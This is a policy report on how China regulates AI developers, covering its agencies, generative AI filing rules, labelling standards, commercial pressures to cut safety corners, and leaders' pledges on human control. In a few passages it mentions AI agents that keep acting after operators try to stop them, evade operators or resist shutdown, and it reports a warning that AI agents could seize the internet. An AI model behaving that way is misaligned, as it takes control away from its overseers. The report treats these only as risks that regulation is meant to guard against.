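# China's AI safety commitments and how it monitors companies that might cut corners for profit

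## Who regulates AI in China, and why companies might cut corners

Several agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), supervise the companies that build and sell AI systems in China. The country has no single AI law, and the agencies rely mostly on their own rules and technical standards. Chinese leaders say that AI must stay safe and under human control, but they also want the industry to grow fast and compete with American rivals. Several of the companies that have to pay for safety work are losing money.

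### The agencies

The CAC is primarily an internet regulator and has long been concerned with what people read and write online. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels on AI-made content. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, it must submit a safety assessment to the CAC, a process called filing (beian, 备案). Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards,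 which works under the CAC and cannot punish anyone itself.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, but it also sets the industry's technical standards and co-signs the CAC's rules, and these roles can conflict. MIIT's research body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests and certifies models. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with ties to CAICT, runs voluntary safety commitments. CAICT and the AIIA can advise developers, but only the CAC and the ministries can order changes to a product.

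The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, investigate cybercrime and check how companies protect their networks. The State Administration for Market Regulation runs the national standards system, according to *AI laws and regulation in China* by the law firm CMS. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, top leaders assigned it to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though they never made the role public and he cannot say how well it works.

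Foreigners often first meet the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. According to Sheehan, it began for diplomatic reasons. In 2024 the US government was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government settled on an association of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and the association made its debut in Paris in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China in international talks. It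 also advises the government. It does not supervise companies or test models itself, although some of its members test models.

Nobody in this system has the specific job of deciding whether a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time) is too dangerous to release. According to Asia Society, the agencies that give orders lack specialists who know how to evaluate such models, and those specialists have no authority to give orders themselves. It sees much the same problem in Washington. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator, but it also builds its own models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see a private company's model before launch.

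### Which texts bind

Chinese AI policy comes in documents of very different force, and news reports often call all of them "rules".

| Type of text | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | The 2023 generative AI measures | Yes, within the limits of higher law |
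| Guideline | Ministries, party bodies, expert committees | The May 2026 opinions on AI agents | No |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body acting on its authority | GB 45438-2025, on labels | Yes |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Not by itself |

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, English text from China Daily) ranks laws above the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and those regulations above departmental rules. Under Article 91, a department may not use its own rules to add to the obligations of companies or citizens unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. The CAC therefore cannot impose a heavy new duty, such as a licence for frontier models, without such grounds. A national AI law could supply them. The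 State Council planned to submit a draft in 2023, but CMS had seen no official text by December 2025.

Guidelines fall outside this ranking. They show officials and companies where policy is heading, but companies are not legally required to follow them. Examples include the opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as groundwork for a later policy framework, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures.

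The Standardization Law (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017) is the key text on standards. Companies must follow mandatory standards and may not sell products or provide services that fall short of them. The state only "encourages" the use of recommended standards, but these can still have legal effect in two ways. A company must disclose which standards it follows, and if it names a recommended one, it can face civil liability if its service doesn't meet that standard's technical requirements. Regulators can also use a recommended standard to judge whether a company has complied with a binding rule. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so a developer that treats it as optional still takes a legal risk.

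### The two senses of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators have to pick one. It appears in the titles of both TC260's "Safety" Governance Framework and GB/T 45654-2025, the basic "security" requirements for generative AI. Anquan includes what officials call content security, such as preventing chatbots from giving politically forbidden answers, which has occupied the CAC most. It also includes what English-speaking researchers usually mean by AI safety, such as preventing an AI agent from continuing to act after its operators have tried to stop it, a failure they call loss of control.

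A promise to keep AI anquan, or a certificate that a model has passed an anquan assessment, may therefore concern either problem. The Shanghai conference reports contain different views on which gets more attention. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that the working definition is security and information control, and he found loss of control largely absent from the labs' priorities. His co-author Paul Triolo thought the emphasis was starting to change and called Xi's conference remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. Sheehan's account of the CAC falls between the two. He says it focused mainly on political content for most of the past five years, but in about the last two has also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

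### What counts as a commercial shortcut

A commercial shortcut is a safety step that a developer skips, weakens or delays because it costs money, time or users. Five types cover most of what a Chinese regulator might worry about:

- Launching without filing. A generative AI product needs two filings, one with the central CAC for its algorithm and one with the provincial CAC for the service, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. A company that skips them reaches the market sooner.
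- Thin testing. The developer runs the tests, but with too few questions or with easy ones, and saves staff time and computing power.
- Leaving out labels. A visible "made by AI" mark can make a video less convincing or an advertisement less attractive, so a service may omit it or make it easy to remove.
- Designing for dependence. A companion chatbot can earn more the longer people talk to it, which gives its maker a reason to hold on to lonely users and to drop the reminders that would send them away.
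- Releasing a capable model before anyone has evaluated it for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify its trained parameters, the developer cannot take the release back.

An inspector can find a missing filing or label from outside the company, but inadequate testing is much harder to detect without the company's own records. An early release may break no rule, since no agency is responsible for carrying out the evaluation. The definition also depends on motive, which outsiders rarely see. A developer may omit a test because it is expensive or because nobody has yet devised a good one.

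### The pressures on developers

Chinese developers have competed on price since May 2024, when DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, cut its input price to 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, the word fragments used for billing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu followed within a week, according to *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, a November 2026 article from the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). The cuts continued in 2026, when Xiaomi lowered some prices by as much as 99% in May and DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. An industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity.

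Since then the market has split. CAICT's normalised average of list prices rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in the first half of 2026, because the makers of the strongest models began to charge more. Five developers released new models within ten days in October, and only Moonshot AI lowered its list price. TMTPost concludes that the price war is over and that developers now compete on what a finished task costs the customer. This may do little to relieve the pressure on safety. A company that closely tracks its computing use has a reason to cut work its customers do not pay for, which includes much of its safety testing.

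Graylin and colleagues report that chatbots and general assistants earn little in China, that video generation is the exception, and that growth comes from abroad. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, earned 60.8% of its revenue outside China in the first half of 2026, according to *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Even heavy use can bring in little money. In September 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 58% of the tokens on Vercel AI Gateway, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models, but accounted for 6.6% of the money. But there are signs of improvement. Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, increased its cloud-services income from about 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

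Zhipu and MiniMax have answered to public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a newspaper comparison of their half-year reports, shows that Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan in the first half of the year, while its adjusted loss grew 12% to 1.96 billion yuan. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $117 million, while its adjusted loss more than doubled to $293 million. On the standard accounting measure, MiniMax's net loss narrowed by 11% to $358 million, as Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reports, and Zhipu's also narrowed. On either measure, both companies spend far more than they earn from sales, so they depend on investors' confidence. In January 2027, the ban on share sales ends for large early holdings in both companies. When an earlier batch of shares became free to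 sell in July 2026, MiniMax's share price fell 18% in a day. Insiders waiting to sell would have reason to oppose delaying a launch for another month of testing.

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Practitioners in Shanghai estimate that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through offshore partners. Several developers told Graylin that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that US restrictions therefore make AI less safe. These developers want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in making this argument. It is still plausible, because thorough evaluations use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Graylin also found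 that the leading labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and seldom as a research priority. If he is right, how much testing they do depends heavily on what the rules require.

The state that sets those rules also owns part of the industry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led a funding round of 50 billion yuan in June 2026 that drew in government money and left him with full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan. TMTPost puts the share of state capital at 27%, up from 2% in the first round. This is probably a share of the money raised, since the whole second round amounted to about 17% of the company. A penalty that delayed DeepSeek's planned stock listing would now cost state investors money, although they are separate from the CAC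 and a stake can give officials a closer view of a company. The conflict of interest is more direct at the local level. Provincial CAC offices receive the filings for generative AI services, while local governments seek shares in start-ups and the central government judges their leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. This does not prove that any office has treated a company leniently.

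### From 2021 to December 2026

The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy describes a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. In 2021 it felt strong and was cracking down on technology companies. The CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rule on deepfakes in January 2023. By then, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had convinced Chinese leaders that the country had fallen behind, and in July 2023 the CAC issued generative AI measures that were softer than its original proposal. TC260 published its safety framework in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 model restored official confidence in January 2025, CnAISDA appeared the next month, and a second version of the framework, which included loss of control among its risks, followed in September. Zhipu and MiniMax went public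 in January 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents in May, and Xi spoke about AI safety in Shanghai in July. DeepSeek raised its second round of funding in late October and planned to apply for a Shanghai listing as early as the end of December 2026.

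## What Chinese leaders and officials have promised

Since 2023, Chinese leaders and diplomats have repeatedly promised that AI will stay safe and under human control. Their speeches don't bind companies or show that anyone has checked them, but officials learn from the speeches what the leadership cares about and what they may act on. Companies listen too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks of New America noted that officials on stage chose their words carefully to signal policies that companies would interpret and might benefit from following.

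### The statements in order

Much of the older wording below comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI escaping human control, compiled the memo to show that Beijing wants to cooperate, so the selection leans toward statements that support that view.

| Date | Speaker or text | Main promise or warning |
|---|---|---|
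| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations, at the Security Council | People must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" |
| October 2023 | Foreign Ministry, Global AI Governance Initiative | Develop technology to prevent AI risks; support UN talks on an international institution to govern AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by China, the United States and others | AI should be developed and used "in a manner that is safe" |
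| November 2024 | President Xi Jinping, meeting President Joe Biden | AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, Davos | "Reckless competition among countries" is leading to a foreseeable danger |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang, Shanghai | People should always control AI; countries should soon agree on a framework for governing it |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, Shanghai | Risk testing, shared information on threats, emergency response |
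| July 2026 | Xi, Shanghai | Keep AI "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | State Security Minister Chen Yixin, in a CAC magazine | Set up a platform to supervise AI security and give early warning of risks |
| November 2026 | Xi, meeting President Donald Trump in Shenzhen | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

The Action Plan has the most practical detail. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a conference report by an organisation that follows AI safety in China, the plan's safety provisions include shared platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety tests, more research into how models work internally, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. But the plan was issued by the conference, not the central government, and Concordia AI could not identify an agency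 responsible for carrying it out.

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 carries more weight. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that his fullest remarks on AI had until then come at closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and outsiders saw only summaries. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve.

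The Chinese text of the speech differs slightly from the official English one. In English, Xi said China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he said China gives equal weight to development and anquan, which means both safety and security (发展和安全并重). He then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Officials who follow the Chinese wording have to deliver both growth and safety, and Xi did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

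### Who is supposed to do what

For its own part, the state has mostly promised to make rules and detect problems early. Xi said that China was continuously improving its laws, policies and ethical principles on AI. He also listed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, although he addressed that passage to all countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads it as a sign of tighter regulation at home, and expects more pre-release testing of models and stricter rules on what developers can release.

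China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on laws covering AI research, development and use. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

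Xi gave no deadline for his safety promises and named no agency to carry them out. He was much more specific about foreign aid. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Outsiders will be able to check those figures much more easily than they can judge whether China has "constantly refined" its measures against loss of control.

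Xi's speech assigns developers no specific safety duties, but the two 2023 documents do. Governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. China's Foreign Ministry said in the Global AI Governance Initiative that developers should make AI more explainable and keep it under human control. Neither document provides for penalties or inspections.

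The CAC and two other agencies were more specific in their May 2026 opinions on AI agents. They want developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The opinions are not binding, although The Straits Times presents these points as requirements.

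Chinese officials make more requests of other governments. They want the UN at the centre of AI governance and more help for poorer countries. Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and Chen complained of foreign restrictions on access to advanced technology. Both remarks fit Beijing's long-standing objection to American chip controls.

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Li proposed in July 2025 and Xi presented as established a year later. Schaefer sees it as a way to compete with the United States over global rules and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI systems. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is making progress. Even if foreign governments agreed to all of this, Chinese developers would not have to run any more safety tests.

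### Competition and profit

When Chinese officials blame competition for AI risks, they usually mean competition between countries. Ding told the Davos audience that if this competition continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi named abuse, malicious use and risks that arise from the technology itself, but did not mention commercial motives. He credited the market and a "well-functioning government" with contributing to China's progress in AI.

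Chen was more willing to say who was to blame. China Daily's summary lists hostile forces that spread political rumours, foreign intelligence agencies that collect data, and Chinese users who carelessly put sensitive information into foreign AI products, but not Chinese developers.

Zheng Nanning, an academic and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, came closer to describing a commercial shortcut. He told the 2025 Shanghai conference that rushing AI into use may give companies or countries a temporary advantage but would probably weaken explainability and human oversight. He was not speaking for the government. He had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, but may not have made the same point there.

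In the statements quoted here, no leader names profit-seeking by Chinese companies as a cause of safety failures. A regulator who wanted to investigate a developer for cutting its testing budget could cite Xi's general remarks about risk, but those remarks don't mention that problem.

Commercial interests may even favour caution on open-source models. Xi encouraged developers to keep sharing their models openly. Schaefer argues that this will get harder because larger models cost more to train, so companies will want to charge for them, and because stronger models are riskier to release. A developer that closes its model to earn more can also still withdraw it. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, but she cannot tell whether the reason is safety or a fear of leaking know-how.

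### What "control" means

Specialists disagree about how far Xi's phrase "human control" refers to the danger that AI systems will stop obeying people. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), and that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used a different expression, "loss of control" (失控), in January 2026 about future technologies in general. His July speech is the first known time he applied it to AI specifically.

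Other evidence suggests that leaders now take this danger seriously. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" may refer to flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, observes that leaders used to mention safety briefly or near the end of their remarks on AI, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also discussed it at length a few days earlier at a national science conference. Lu thinks the emphasis changed because the problem seemed distant when Chinese models lagged, but no longer does now that they are close to the frontier.

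The CAC's experts have gone further than Xi. Safety frameworks drawn up under the CAC's guidance have included a loss-of-control scenario since 2024, and an expert commentary on its website linked that risk to human survival.

Chen's article supports a more political reading. He warned of threats to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". According to The Straits Times, he also wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's summary contains nothing about AI escaping human control. This focus is partly to be expected from a minister of state security, but the article appeared in the CAC's own magazine, two months after Xi's speech.

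Arcesati finds another meaning in an essay that the party's leading theory journal published the day before Xi spoke. She reads it as describing a broad idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. She is not convinced that Chinese leaders share international safety researchers' worries about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Xi's wording makes it unlikely that he meant only censorship and cybersecurity. It is less clear that anything has changed for developers. The CAC already has companies test what their chatbots say about forbidden subjects, but guarding against loss of control would also require testing whether an agent can evade its operators or resist shutdown. Lu finds that China still focuses on AI applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. She leaves open whether Xi's words will lead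 to action.

### The proposed slowdown

The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development came from an American company, not the US government. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He warned that without a slowdown, large groups of AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

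Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him about slowing down, but Trump did not, saying the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins".

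Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development (People's Daily Online, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China (quoted in The Pioneer, *China rejects Anthropic CEO's call to curb its AI development*, 2026).

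The timing was poor because, a few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models.

Guo was responding to a package that would have asked China to slow down while the United States kept limiting its access to chips, and the American president had already dismissed the idea. His reported answer is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown on equal terms, and it did not address whether frontier AI development is moving too fast to be safe. It does show that officials were unwilling to endorse slowing down even in principle, only two months after Xi had spoken about loss of control.

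### The talks with the United States

China and the United States first held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, and Xi and Biden reached their agreement on nuclear weapons that November. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When Trump visited China that May, he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's announcement of the agreement gave no details of what the talks would cover, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal groups. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety.

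Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended that the talks focus on narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that Washington had defined alone. Neither scholar spoke for the government, but a channel for AI incidents was among the first things the two governments agreed on.

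China and the United States held a first session on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

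Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. The exchange on testing could bear directly on commercial shortcuts if it led Chinese officials to ask what their own developers do before release, but it would not give any Chinese agency the power to require tests.

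Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of the result. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent described a more definite result, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention military AI. Even if Bessent is right, the agreement would restrain armed forces but would not affect how companies test commercial models.

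Neither account reports a session of the new dialogue. Four days after the summit, Brookings, a Washington research institute, scheduled an online discussion called *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes AI chips and export controls as unresolved disputes. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

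## What the binding rules require of developers

The speeches and summits have not changed developers' legal duties. For chatbots, those duties come mainly from the Interim Measures on generative AI. The CAC and six other agencies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Nearly all of the duties in the measures begin only when a company offers a model to the public in mainland China.

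### The Interim Measures, article by article

Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt, according to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English translation in a database of AI laws. Products sold only abroad also fall outside the measures, which matters for a developer such as MiniMax, which earns more than half of its revenue in other countries. A developer that sells through other companies is still covered, because Article 22 counts it as a provider if it offers its service through an API, a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model.

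Articles 7 and 8 cover training. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have people's consent or another legal ground before they use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If people tag the data by hand, the provider must write clear tagging rules, train the taggers and spot-check their work. An inspector can easily check whether tagging rules exist, but it is much harder to judge whether a company's measures were effective. Article 7 sets no error rate or sample size, which leaves developers plenty of room to save money on cleaning their data.

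The duties on content are more definite. Article 4 forbids output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains obscenity or false and harmful information. Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates, so the provider can less easily blame the user. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report to regulators. It must also act against users who break the law with its service.

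Some duties in Article 4 are closer to what English speakers call safety. Providers must take steps against discrimination and may not endanger other people's physical or mental health. The health duty is the closest to a general duty of care, but the measures include no test for it.

Article 11 requires providers to keep what users type confidential. They may not collect personal information they do not need or illegally keep records that would identify a user. Chat records can help train the next model, so obeying this article can mean giving up useful training data. Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures to stop minors from relying too heavily on a service or becoming addicted to it. It does not mention adults, although a separate rule on human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

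Providers must also give the public an easy way to complain, publish their deadlines for responding, and report back on the outcome. Under Article 18, users can complain directly to regulators, so the CAC does not depend entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

Article 19 requires a provider to explain, if regulators ask, where its training data came from, what types of data it used, how it tagged them and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give technical help. The list is open-ended, so an inspector could probably ask for test records too, and might discover that a company had tested too little. But the article sets no schedule for inspections. Inspectors must also keep business secrets confidential, so outsiders will rarely learn what they find.

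The measures contain no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The accounting firm PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets this as a preference for first guiding companies to correct themselves.

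### How a chatbot gets filed

Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The article does not list grounds for refusal or set officials a deadline, and the CAC has developed most of the procedure through practice. The article also does not state that the filing must come before launch, but companies treat filing as a condition of public release.

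A start-up in Beijing with its own model would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the model, or pays an outside firm to do so, and writes a safety assessment. TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024) set out the first basic requirements, and GB/T 45654-2025 has since taken over that role.
2. It submits the assessment to the CAC's Beijing office. The package usually also includes an application form, the user agreement, the tagging rules, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
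3. The Beijing office checks the papers and puts its own questions to the model. It can ask for corrections before it passes the application on.
4. The central CAC completes the filing and issues a number.
5. The company separately files its algorithm through a CAC website, with a description of what the algorithm does and a self-assessment.
6. Once the chatbot is online, the company displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page.

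The developer therefore runs the first tests itself or chooses who runs them, so it could save money at this stage by testing less thoroughly. The main protection is the Beijing office's own questioning, which gives a developer that expects hard questions a reason to prepare properly, at least on the subjects officials usually ask about.

Filing a model in Beijing now takes two months on average, less than before, because the city gives applicants one-to-one guidance. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that city officials announced this in February 2026, at a press conference about making Beijing a leading city for the digital economy. They also announced that 216 models had been filed there, the most of any place in China. The city was presenting a safety procedure as a service to business, and officials who want to keep the average low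 have a reason not to ask for another round of tests. Faster filing does not prove that they test less, though, because guidance may simply help companies avoid paperwork mistakes.

Officials have clearer instructions for the algorithm filing than for the model assessment. Under the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, they can reject incomplete papers and must give reasons within 30 working days. They can also cancel a filing obtained with false material and, in serious cases, fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The Interim Measures have no such provisions for the model assessment. Officials who dislike a chatbot's answers can keep asking for corrections, and the measures set no deadline that the applicant can cite. Article 23 treats permits separately, and a filing is formally a lighter requirement, but officials who can delay a launch this way have much of the power of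 a licensing authority.

A company whose product directly calls another developer's filed model, through an API or in another way, registers with the local CAC office and does not need a national filing. It must still display which model it uses and the filing or registration number. This simpler process spares small companies a great deal of testing, but one developer's assessment may then support hundreds of products with different users and risks. Because the process covers only products that call a filed model directly, a company that retrains the model first cannot assume that it qualifies. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that, under the 2023 deepfake rule, both the company that runs a service and the one that supplies its technology may have to file their algorithms.

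By 31 October 2026, companies had completed national filings for 1,245 generative AI services and local registrations for 955 applications or features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Companies completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one human-like companion.

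These totals show that many companies go through the procedure, but it is hard to tell how strict it is because the CAC's announcement doesn't say how many applications officials refused or companies withdrew. The announcement also lists only one service whose filing details changed in those two months, although several developers released new models in October. Some may have filed their new models as new services, or updated a filed service without having to report it. Companies do sometimes report changes. In November, Apple added tablets and laptops to the filing for its Apple Intelligence features, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

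### Labels on AI-made content

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and video, and refers to the 2023 deepfake rule for details. The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator have since issued a fuller rule, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must follow both this rule and its accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025.

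Where AI-made content could mislead the public, the provider must add a label that people can see or hear. Text needs words or a symbol at the beginning, middle or end. Audio needs a spoken notice or a sound cue, and video needs a mark on its opening frame. The provider must also embed a label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file. This label identifies the content as AI-made and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number.

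Social media and video platforms have to check for these embedded labels. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that AI made the content. If it finds none, but the uploader declares that AI made the content or the platform detects signs of AI, it must warn viewers that AI may have been involved.

Some customers will pay for a video without a visible mark, and a provider may leave the mark out at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. The embedded label should stay in the file, but a screen recording of the video won't contain it. The rule forbids people to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to offer tools for doing so. Like the Interim Measures, it relies on other laws for its penalties.

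### The revised Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law supplies some of the fines that these rules lack. In October 2025, legislators adopted a 14-article amendment, the first change to the law since it took effect in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The revised law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

Article 20, the new AI article that drew attention in news of the amendment, gives developers no duties, so a company cannot violate it. Under the article, the state supports AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision.

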